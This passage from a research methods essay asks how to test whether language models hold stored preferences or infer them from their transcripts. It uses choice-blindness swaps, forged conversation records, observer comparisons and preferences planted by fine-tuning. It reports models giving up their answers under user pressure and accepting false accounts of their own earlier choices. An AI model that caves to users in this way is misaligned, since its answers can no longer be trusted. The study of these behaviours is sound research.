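- In the procedure based on Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, only contradictions that threatened the character's view of themselves as moral or competent counted.
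- In the Bem procedure, it asked what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation they were in, and what such a person would do there.

They then simulated the 1959 peg-turning study, raising the payments to $5 and $200. The table gives the average enjoyment ratings on a scale from −5 to +5.

| | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
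| Festinger procedure | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson procedure | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem procedure | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| No procedure | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three procedures produced higher ratings after the small payment than after the large one, as in the 1959 experiment. So even when researchers spell out the theories step by step, they can't use this rating to distinguish them.

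Without a procedure, the size of the payment made no clear difference. Matyas and colleagues say that this version showed no attitude change in any experiment, but in this one both paid groups rated the task well above the control group. Characters who had called the task fun rated it more highly whatever they were paid, as content carry-over would predict. The experiment used a different model playing human characters and varied payment instead of choice, so it isn't a failed replication of the work on GPT-4o.

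The simulations show that each procedure can produce the human pattern, but they don't show that language models use any of these procedures unprompted. Matyas and colleagues adjusted the scenarios by hand until the effects appeared. At first, some characters treated peg-turning as a meditative exercise, and others lied to the next participant just to help a stressed experimenter. The researchers added memories stating that the task was tedious and that $5 was a very small amount. They also told the model in the Festinger procedure that people usually rationalise completed actions rather than reverse them.

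The procedures gave different results under one manipulation, in which characters wrote about a value that mattered to them before the main task. Such writing tends to reduce later attitude change in people. In the Aronson procedure, the exercise reduced attitude change whether or not the value was relevant to the task, while in the other two it did so only when the value was relevant. An experimenter could have a model write about an unrelated value before the essay on poems or contracts, and see whether the effect of choice shrinks. The control should be a neutral passage of the same length, because any extra text might dilute the essay's influence. The result would need careful replication, since the writing exercise increased attitude change in the early simulations until the researchers revised the scenarios.

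## Misreport or replace the model's recorded choice

Essay experiments vary the circumstances in which a model took a position, while a *choice swap* changes the position itself. The experimenter tells or shows the model that it chose the contract when it really chose the harbour poem. Psychologists first tried this on people, with a card trick.

### Choice blindness in people

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

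Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting those who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. It occurs with tastes as well as faces. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a supermarket tasting in which shoppers missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

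People explained the false choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as saying that a solemn-looking woman had smiled. So someone can accept a false choice out loud while still basing their reasons on the real one.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) then tested whether misreporting people's choices changes what they choose next. Forty people went through the card trick, rated the faces, and chose again from the same pairs with no swaps. They picked their original face again 93.3% of the time when the pair had not been swapped in the first round, and 56.6% of the time when it had. For swaps they had missed, the figure was 43.8%.

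A swap also makes people look at the rejected face for longer, which might itself make them like it. In a further experiment, the researchers showed some participants the rejected face for ten seconds without suggesting that they had chosen it. These people were consistent 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they chose. In the group that went through the card trick, consistency was 61.6% after a swap and 83.3% without one.

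Exposure probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could explain a good part of it, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that it can't be the mechanism. The swap lowered consistency by about 22 points and exposure lowered it by 10, and the difference between those drops has a standard error of about 10 points. The counterpart of exposure in a language model is content carry-over, so a choice swap on a model needs a similar control.

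### Why a false choice is useful

Before choice blindness experiments, psychologists usually studied the effect of choosing by asking people to rate several items, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall. Many psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern can appear even when preferences never change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what the person already preferred.

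Suppose a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, then chooses the apple over the banana. If the child's real preferences differ slightly, three rankings of the fruits fit that choice, and two of them put the cherry above the banana. When the child next chooses between the banana and the cherry, we should expect the banana only about a third of the time, even if rejecting it had no effect. In an earlier experiment with four-year-olds, 37% of the time the children chose the item they had previously rejected. The experimenters compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting the item had made the children like it less.

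Chen and Risen tested their objection by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. When students chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. When they chose after it, the prints still moved apart by 1.75 places, which the choice can't have caused because the students hadn't made it yet. In a second study with 100 students, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places (p = .06), so choosing may also have some real effect.

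Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's supporting theorem is incorrect, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The art-print results don't depend on the theorem.

The same problem arises when an experimenter compares a language model's answers across different questions. Suppose a model picks the creative task 90% of the time on half the pairs and 10% of the time on the other half, and its earlier answers don't influence later ones. If it is asked about the same pair twice, it will pick the creative task the second time in 82% of the cases where it picked that task first, and in 18% of the cases where it picked the practical task first. This gap comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds of pair, but an experimenter could mistake it for a large effect of the first answer.

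Repeating one prompt avoids this. Every run starts with the same weights and context, so only chance determines whether a run produces "poem" or "contract". If the model wrote no reasoning first, any systematic difference in its later answers must come from the recorded choice. But a model that picks the poem 99% of the time will rarely produce "contract" runs for comparison, so the experimenter has to write "contract" into the record instead.

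Forging also solves Chen and Risen's problem across different pairs, because the experimenter decides what goes in the record. In their 2013 study, Johansson and colleagues swapped half of the target pairs at random, so a participant had an even chance of receiving the left-hand face whichever face they preferred. The researchers then regrouped the trials by the face that participants received. In the final ratings, when participants had received the left-hand face, they rated it 0.9 points above the right-hand face on a ten-point scale. When they had received the right-hand face, they rated the left-hand face 0.1 points below it.

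### Three kinds of swap for a language model

With a language model, the experimenter can misreport the choice, rewrite the record of it, or remove the record and make a claim about what the model chose. An objection from the model means something different in each case.

| Kind of swap | What the context contains | What could lead the model to object |
|---|---|---|
| Misreport | The real choice and the user's false description of it | Looking up the real choice |
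| Rewritten record | Only the false choice, in the assistant's turn | A stored preference for the other option, or something odd about the inserted text |
| Removed record | Only the user's claim about an earlier choice | A stored preference for the other option, or the lack of any record |

In a misreport, the transcript still shows that the assistant chose the poem, but the user says "so you preferred the contract". A model can correct this by comparing two pieces of text, as it could if the user misquoted a train timetable, so the correction doesn't show that the model prefers poems. A model that accepts the misreport may still have a preference but avoid contradicting the user.

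Rewriting the record removes the original answer. If nothing else in the transcript indicates that the model chose the poem, the model has nothing to compare the false record with. A forged record of "contract" is then identical, token for token, to a real one from a session in which the model actually chose the contract.

A model therefore can't detect this kind of forgery as such, but it may still object more often to forged records than to true ones. Let p be the probability that the model picks the poem in a fresh session, r_c how often it objects when the record says "contract", and r_p how often it objects when the record says "poem". True records say "poem" with probability p, and forged ones say "contract" with probability p. The difference between the objection rates for forged and true records is

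(2p − 1)(r_c − r_p).

If p is 0.8, r_c is 30% and r_p is 5%, the model objects to 25% of forged records and 10% of true ones. The rest of the transcript is the same for both, so this difference is evidence of a stored preference if the experimenter has balanced the order and labels of the options. As with fresh sessions, the model could still be inferring from its role what an assistant would prefer. Reporting r_c − r_p directly is clearest, because the difference between forged and true records also shrinks when p is close to 0.5.

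A model may recognize a longer forged answer by its style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted answers that argued for a chosen position in a few sentences, then told the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier turns and asked it to reply "me" or "not me". This wording may lead a model to say "not me" about any answer, so the experimenter needs to ask the same question about genuine answers. Even then, the model could be saying "not me" because the phrasing is unfamiliar. To rule this out, the experimenter should take the inserted answers from the same model's other sessions, including its genuine arguments for the contract.

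People's objections can be misleading too. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if an incorrect action had led to them. Researchers can change whether a language model disowns inserted words by altering its activations.

When the experimenter removes the record, the user might open a new conversation by saying "last time you told me you would rather summarise the contract". The model can correctly reply that it can't see any earlier conversation, whether or not the claim is true. The experimenter should count this reply separately from those that reject the claim as out of character, such as "that doesn't sound like me, I would have picked the poem". If the model rejects "contract" claims as out of character more often than "poem" claims, that is again evidence of a stored preference. Acceptance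 is harder to interpret here, because the user is the model's only source of information about the choice.

### Misreporting the choices of fifteen models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested misreports on 15 models from eight developers. Each model read 200 pairs of AI replies, taken from a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic compiled, and said which reply in each pair was better and why. Its answer stayed in the context while the user responded in one of three ways:

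- In the misreport condition, the user said "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, or the reverse, and asked it to elaborate.
- In the control condition, the user said the same thing with the correct letter.
- In the pressure condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

Nine models accepted the misreport at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. This median excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error added the misreport to their pressure condition.

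The models that reliably corrected the misreport could clearly read their earlier answers, yet most models gave up those answers when the user disagreed. These conditions test different things, since a model that changes its answer under pressure may still be able to identify what it chose before. The user also gave an opinion and asked the model to reconsider in the same message, so it isn't clear how often a neutral request to reconsider would have had the same result.

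Wu also ran the misreport after limiting each model's first answer to a label without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model became less likely to accept the misreport, and six almost never accepted it, with or without reasons in their first answer. The abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but is far from typical.

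Wu suggests that some models compare the user's claim with the text of their earlier answer, while others go back to the two replies. But the label, a single letter, was still in the context, so any of the models could have caught the misreport by checking it. A paragraph of reasons makes the contradiction easier to notice, and a model may be more willing to dismiss a single letter as a mistake. Neither result shows whether the models had a stored preference for the reply they chose.

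Wu reports that models accepted the misreport more often when their preference was weak. The study counted a preference as strong if the model had picked the same reply as the human annotators, and as weak otherwise. This doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred a reply, because a model can firmly disagree with the annotators or barely agree with them. In a separate part of the study, 50 people agreed with the annotators' labels only 56.1% of the time, so the labels are also a poor guide to how close a choice was. Asking each model to choose repeatedly in fresh sessions would measure strength directly, though the scale trap would still apply to any comparison of percentages.

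The study also didn't include an independent choice after the misreport. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 at first preferred reply B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps. After the misreport, it called B confusing and praised A for being direct. This doesn't establish that its preference had changed, because the user had just told the model which side to defend. If the model had gone back to B when someone neutral asked it to choose again, the misreport would not have changed its preference.

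The 50 people also had their choices swapped, and they noticed only 9.0% of the time, far less often than most of the models. The comparison isn't fair, because the page on which people explained their choice showed only the swapped reply. They had to rely on memory, whereas the models had both replies and their own answer in context.

### Secret choices

Some experiments ask a model to make a choice without revealing it, so there may be no choice to replace. Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether there was one in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, as part of a framework for studying deception. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test software wrote the "DONE" itself and, in some versions, added yes-or-no questions with scripted answers. It then asked which option the model had chosen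 and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's scores.

The model had made no particular choice until it wrote one down. The probabilities were spread across the ten options, and every run had the same text up to that point, so the model could not have secretly picked 3 in one run and 7 in another. It may lean towards 7, but that lean is present in every run.

The results changed once a choice was in the transcript. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9% probability to that answer. Shkolnikov also sampled an option from the model and wrote it into the conversation. Later answers favoured that option in about 99% of branches, and the model's explanations matched it too.

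The question was which option the model had chosen, and the transcript contained the answer. The model could get this right by reading the transcript correctly, so the 99% figure need not reflect strong self-inference. To find out whether the record created a preference, the experimenter would have to ask the model to choose again.

Shkolnikov's argument applies to models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first could name an option in its hidden reasoning, and the choice would then exist as text while the reasoning stayed in the context. Without such reasoning, a model asked to choose a task privately leaves no recorded choice for the experimenter to replace. If the experimenter then announces a task as the model's choice, the announcement can conflict only with the model's general preferences, as in the removed-record design.

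### Measuring acceptance, justification and later choices

A model might accept a false record to be agreeable, defend it because the user asked for reasons, and still choose the poem next time. These are separate outcomes, so the experimenter should measure them in separate branches of the conversation:

1. Estimate S for a few dozen pairs of tasks in fresh sessions, showing the options in both orders. Include pairs where the model is close to even and pairs where it strongly prefers one task.
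2. For each pair, write a transcript in which the assistant picks one of the tasks in a short, fixed sentence. Choose the recorded task at random and leave out any reasoning.
3. Copy the transcript into three branches, so that an answer to one question can't influence the others.
4. In the acceptance branch, ask whether the recorded answer is the one the model gave, without naming either task.
5. In the justification branch, ask why the model made that choice, again without naming either task.
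6. In the later-choice branch, say that the earlier job is finished, that both tasks are available again and that either is fine. Then ask the model to choose.
7. Repeat the later-choice branch with the recorded sentence credited to another assistant, much as Kumaran and colleagues credited a visible answer to another model.

For acceptance, the main result is r_c − r_p, the difference in objections between the two records. The experimenter should also report the overall objection rate, because this test is unlikely to detect a preference in a model that almost never objects.

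Raters in Wu's human study usefully coded whether each explanation described the reply shown, described the one the person had chosen, or was too vague to tell. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people raised no objection but gave reasons that matched their original choice, compared with 21.0% that matched the swapped reply. Memory could explain this in people, but a model has no memory of its original choice once the record is rewritten. If it defends the contract named in the new record by saying that it enjoys inventing things, the reason must come from how it evaluates the tasks now.

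The raters shouldn't know which task the model prefers. If another language model rates the responses, people should check a sample of its ratings. Wu's two AI raters agreed on 95.8% of the models' responses to misreports, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. When nearly every response belongs to one category, raters can agree on most responses and still disagree about many of the rare cases.

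As in the earlier authorship tests, comparing the model's later choices between the two records under each stated author gives C and O. If each of the four conditions has 200 answers and the choices split about evenly, the standard error of O is about 0.14 in log-odds. As before, asking about a related pair of tasks guards against copying.

In another branch, the experimenter can ask the model to explain the recorded choice before it chooses again. Johansson and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of believing in a false choice from the effect of explaining it, because their participants always did both. With a model, the experimenter can compare later choices with and without the explanation. If the record changes the later choice only after the model has explained it, the explanation accounts for most of the effect, possibly through content carry-over.

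The experimenter should keep every trial when analyzing later choices, including those in which the model would object to the record. A model probably objects most when it strongly prefers the other task, so dropping those trials would leave mostly weak preferences, which are easier to shift. This would bring back the problem that Chen and Risen identified. The same problem may have affected the comparison between noticed and unnoticed swaps in the 2013 study. People chose their original face again 82.5% of the time when they had noticed the swap and 43.8% when they hadn't, but people with firmer preferences may have been more likely both to notice the swap and to repeat their choice.

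## Test for self-knowledge that the transcript does not contain

A choice swap measures how far a false record can move a model's answers, but not whether the model has information about its preferences that the conversation leaves out. Researchers can test for this by comparing the model's self-report with a guess by an outsider who has read the same transcript. If the self-report is reliably more accurate, it can't be based on the transcript alone.

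Bem compared people with outside observers in the 1960s. An experimenter can also train a known preference into a language model's weights, where no reader of the transcript can see it, and check whether the model reports it.

### Bem's observers

Bem told observers about a student in the peg-turning study who had praised the tasks for either one dollar or twenty, and asked them to guess how much the student had liked the tasks. The observers couldn't feel the student's boredom, but they guessed that the student liked the tasks more when the payment was one dollar, which matched the pattern in the students' own ratings. So the students could have inferred their own attitudes in the same way the observers did.

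This shows that inference is enough to produce the ratings, but not that the students relied on it. Someone who sees a colleague hold their jaw and phone a dentist will guess that the colleague has a toothache, but the colleague will say the same without having inferred it from the phone call.

Agreement also depends on what the observers attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) reported that observers who focused on the person reproduced the ratings of people whose attention was on themselves, while observers who focused on the situation reproduced the ratings of people whose attention was on their surroundings. Asking a model only "What does this speaker like?" may therefore produce a different match from asking what the circumstances would lead a speaker to do, so both questions are worth trying.

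### Language models as observers

Suppose a transcript shows that the assistant chose the harbour poem over the rental contract. The experimenter wants to know how often the model would invent a bedtime story rather than check an invoice, and asks for an estimate in three ways:

- The speaker answers about itself, with the transcript as its own earlier conversation.
- The same model answers in a fresh session, with the transcript quoted as another assistant's conversation.
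- A different model receives the same quotation and the same question.

The experimenter then measures the true rate by having the speaker's model choose between the two tasks in many fresh sessions. Doing this for a few dozen pairs of tasks lets the experimenter check which answers are right, whereas Bem could check only whether observers agreed with the students.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
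| All three are equally accurate | The self-report adds nothing to what a reader could work out |
| The speaker and the same-model observer both beat the different model | The weights contribute, but the model need not know that the transcript is its own |
| The speaker beats both observers | The model uses something about itself that it doesn't use when it judges a stranger |

The same-model observer has the speaker's weights, so its guesses about a stranger's preferences may be based on its own preferences. Without this observer, an experimenter could mistake that projection for self-knowledge.

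Matching estimates from the speaker and the observer are consistent with self-inference but don't prove it. The speaker may have a stored preference for creative work and have acted on it in the transcript. The observer would then infer the preference from the transcript, the speaker would report it from its weights, and their estimates would match. The estimates would also match if most AI models like the same tasks, because the observer could guess correctly without reading the transcript.

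Assigning the recorded choice at random removes the first problem. Suppose the transcript records the practical task as the choice in two different pairs, but in fresh sessions the model picks the creative task 90% of the time for one pair and 50% for the other. An observer who sees only the transcript has no reason to estimate different rates for the two pairs unless the tasks themselves provide a clue. If the model estimates a higher rate for the 90% pair, and a different model reading the same transcript does not, the extra information came from the original model's weights.

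Across many pairs, the experimenter can fit

y = β₀ + β₁·g + β₂·m,

where y is the true rate in log-odds, g the observer's estimate and m the model's estimate of itself, both also in log-odds. A positive β₂ means that the self-report helps to predict the model's behaviour even when the observer's estimate is known. One noisy observer isn't enough, though, because a second noisy reading of the same public clues would also improve the prediction. Averaging the estimates of several observers makes this less likely.

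Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) made nearly the same three-way comparison with sampling temperature in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The model that wrote the sentence was no better at judging the temperature than the same model or a different one judging the sentence from outside.

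This experiment is a good template for testing preferences, but its results are weak evidence about them. Neither writers nor observers were more accurate than chance, so there was hardly any knowledge to compare. Also, unlike a stored preference, temperature doesn't affect the scores a model computes, so the model is unlikely to know its temperature except from its text.

### An observer of equal ability

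A weak observer may do worse than the speaker because it reads transcripts badly, and a strong observer may do better than a speaker that has real self-knowledge but expresses it clumsily. Song and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In practice, the speaker and the observer should get the same information and be allowed the same amount of reasoning.

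Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, accounted for differences in ability by testing pairs of models in both directions. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples) to answer hypothetical questions about its own output, such as what the second character would be or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned the other model in the pair on the same number of facts about the first.

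On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. If one model had simply been the better predictor, it should have been more accurate in both comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more training didn't close the gap.

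The questions contained no record of earlier choices, so the models can't have inferred their answers from one. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out what it would say and then identify the relevant property of that response. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this kind of simulation gives a model privileged access to itself but isn't introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states. Experimenters don't need to show introspection in that sense if they only want to know whether an answer came from the weights or the transcript.

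The advantage had limits. Before the fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. They also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. In predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o scored 76.5% and Llama itself scored 74.5%.

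The two models in each pair also differed in more than identity. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. They measured which of two sentences each of 21 open models assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which sentence was grammatical and compared the results. Some of the models were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-twin's probabilities. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves, so the two results can both be right.

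More recent work is divided. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain their own and each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for the model explaining itself. Success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to act in particular ways). According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predict themselves better because they can access their learned abstractions, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

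A preference experiment should include a simple text classifier as one of its observers, because a model may be able to predict a label from the words in the prompt even when the label comes from its own activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment on how models resolve conflicts between a fact in their weights, such as the capital of France, and a false claim in the context. The original researchers had used the model's activations to measure the strength of each side, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Gemma 3 27B predicted the group for the stored fact correctly 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

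### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Many claims about preferences are more general than a choice between two tasks. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict how their own behaviour varies across situations, using nine evaluations and 12 model configurations. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many academic subjects. They correlated the model's predicted rates with the measured ones.

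| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for an outside analyst |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

The middle row is the closest to an observer reading a transcript, and there the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, did better than the models themselves. It may have been better at reading records than some of the smaller models. But the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's, which a difference in ability can't explain.

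An experimenter could find no self-knowledge simply because there was none to find. If all assistants prefer poems, anyone can predict that this one will. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to one model as

1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r_pool at 0.6 and c at 0.8, about 44% of the variation would be specific to the model. The actual figure ranged from about 4% for the difficulty of exam subjects to about 97% for some tests of agents following policies. A preference experiment should use tasks on which models disagree.

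After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, models' predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation with their own behaviour (+0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar warn that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Models also estimated their own harmful behaviour as 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of AI agents in general. Using pairs of tasks in which neither choice sounds more virtuous should reduce this bias.

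Binder and colleagues asked about single outputs, which a model may be able to compute as it answers. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations, which no single computation produces. If this explains why their results differ, "I would pick the poem here" deserves more trust than "I generally prefer creative work", because a model asked about its general tastes has more need to infer them from the transcript or from what it knows about AI assistants.

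### Whether the model keeps another speaker consistent

A model that sticks to its recorded choice may be doing what it would do for any character. To test this, the experimenter can randomly pick the poem or the contract, write a transcript in which an assistant called Robin chooses it, and have the model continue as Robin when offered a related pair of tasks. A matching transcript presents the same choice as the model's own, and the model answers as itself.

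E_self is the effect of the record for the model, and E_other is the effect for Robin. Each is half the difference in log-odds between the two records, as before.

The model should write Robin's next turn rather than say which task Robin will probably choose. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that Robin picks creative tasks 80% of the time or 20% of the time. After Robin picks the poem once, the chance of another creative choice is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If asked for the likelier option, the model should answer "creative" every time, which would make the first choice seem to affect the next one far more than it does. If the model writes Robin's turn, it can choose the creative task in about 68% of runs. If Robin had picked a contract first, the chance of a creative choice would be 32%, so E_other would be about 0.75.

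If E_self and E_other are equal, a general tendency to keep speakers consistent is enough to explain the model's persistence. That would count against the drive for self-consistency that Kumaran and colleagues proposed, but not against Bem's theory.

If E_self is larger, the model gives its own record extra weight, perhaps because it trusts its own judgement or treats the choice as a commitment. If E_self is smaller, the model is probably using information besides the record. For example, a model that picks creative tasks 80% of the time in fresh sessions, and still does so after a recorded contract, isn't treating itself the way it treats Robin.

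A change of perspective can affect a model even when ownership isn't the issue. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the effect of persuasive messages, both in the first person and as observers. GLM-4.7 gave the same judgement from both perspectives 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 41% of the time, appearing receptive to persuasion in the first person and resistant as an observer. Having the model write Robin's turn in the first person makes the two conditions more alike. The experimenter should also run both conditions without any recorded choice, to see what the model already expects of Robin and of itself.

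### Planting a preference

With a natural preference, the experimenter has to estimate S from the model's behaviour and can never be sure where the preference came from. If the experimenter instead picks a preference at random and trains it into the weights, its origin is known, and the model can't infer the preference from a stereotype of what AI assistants like.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute at random. The decision-maker chose whichever option had the higher score

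ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅,

where the ω's are the weights and the o's the option's attributes on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models applied. The estimated weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate sessions, with no choices in view, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

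The original models, which lacked the planted preferences, were unusually good observers for comparison because they had almost the same abilities and general knowledge as the trained models. Their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports contained information learned from the choices that was not in any transcript. Further training on accurate reports for half the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

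However, the preferences belonged to characters. A model might learn that Macbeth hates high ceilings as it learns any other fact about Macbeth, without acquiring a preference that it would express as itself. A test of stored preference should use training examples in which the assistant chooses in its own role, with no other name in the prompt.

### Adding a history that contradicts the plant

Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate sessions, so their results show what a model can report without seeing its earlier choices. The next step is to show the model a false record of choices. A convenient way to set this up is to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one to favour creative work and the other to favour practical work. The experimenter should balance the order and labels of the options in the training examples, or the copies may learn to prefer a position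 or label instead of a type of work.

Suppose training brings the copies to picking the poem 80% and 20% of the time in fresh sessions, a gap of 2.77 in log-odds. Both then receive an identical transcript in which the assistant chose the contract. Here is what would happen if the record moved the log-odds by 1, and what would happen if it replaced the stored preference altogether:

| | Copy trained towards the poem | Copy trained towards the contract | Gap in log-odds |
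|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 80% | 20% | 2.77 |
| False record adds to the stored preference | 60% | 8% | 2.77 |
| False record replaces the stored preference | 27% | 27% | 0 |

The two copies read the same words, so any gap between their answers must come from the training. The share of the original gap that remains shows how much of the stored preference still affects the answer. Comparing the two copies' average log-odds with and without the record shows the record's effect. Attributing the record to another assistant then separates C from O as before.

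The experimenter should ask for a choice in one branch of the conversation and a self-report in another. The false record might not change the choices but still lead both copies to say that they prefer contracts. In that case, the model would be choosing based on its weights but describing itself based on the transcript, and an experiment that measured only choices or only self-reports would not detect the difference.

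With 200 answers from each copy, the standard error of the gap is about 0.25 when the rates are 80% and 20%. The experimenter still needs several pairs of copies, because one pair represents only two training runs. Planting preferences of different strengths also helps, by training on choices that favour the poem 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. This tests Bem's condition of weak internal cues better than comparing natural preferences does, because strong and weak natural preferences usually concern different tasks.

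### Whether training taught a self-description

Training a model on its choices may also teach it to describe itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks, and the models could then describe these tendencies without any clue in the context. Song and colleagues mention one that had learned to write insecure code and reported, "The code I write is insecure". Plunkett and colleagues note that such a model may be examining its own tendency, or that the training may have taught it both the tendency and the description. They acknowledge that the same could be true of their own results.

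Some evidence suggests that one change can produce both the trained behavior and the model's description of it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes later work by Bozoukov and colleagues, who found that an activation direction specific to the trained trait can account for this kind of self-awareness. If training makes "risk-taker" part of the assistant's character, the model may take risks and call itself a risk-taker without either causing the other.

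Whether the model draws on the preference itself or on a learned description of it, the report comes from the model's weights, so it can't be an inference from the conversation. But a learned description may outlast the preference or be wrong about its strength. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported quantities for hundreds of random preference weights. A simple description such as "I like large condos" couldn't produce those quantities, though a model might still have learned them as facts.

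One test is to change the model's preference again and check whether its self-description changes too. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had relied on a fixed self-description from the earlier training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. But Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that this training also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described their earlier behaviour.

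If a model has been trained to prefer poems, the experimenter could train it in small steps until it picks them only half the time, using examples that contain only choices, and collect a self-report after each step. If the final self-report still describes a love of poems, it comes from a learned description that no longer matches the model's choices.

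## Compare stated attitudes with internal measurements

A model's self-description can persist after the preference it describes is gone, so it helps to measure the preference without relying on the model's words. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can record activations while the model reads about a task and use them to estimate how favourably it rates that task. The experimenter can then check whether editing the history changes this estimate or only the model's stated preference.

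### Training a preference probe

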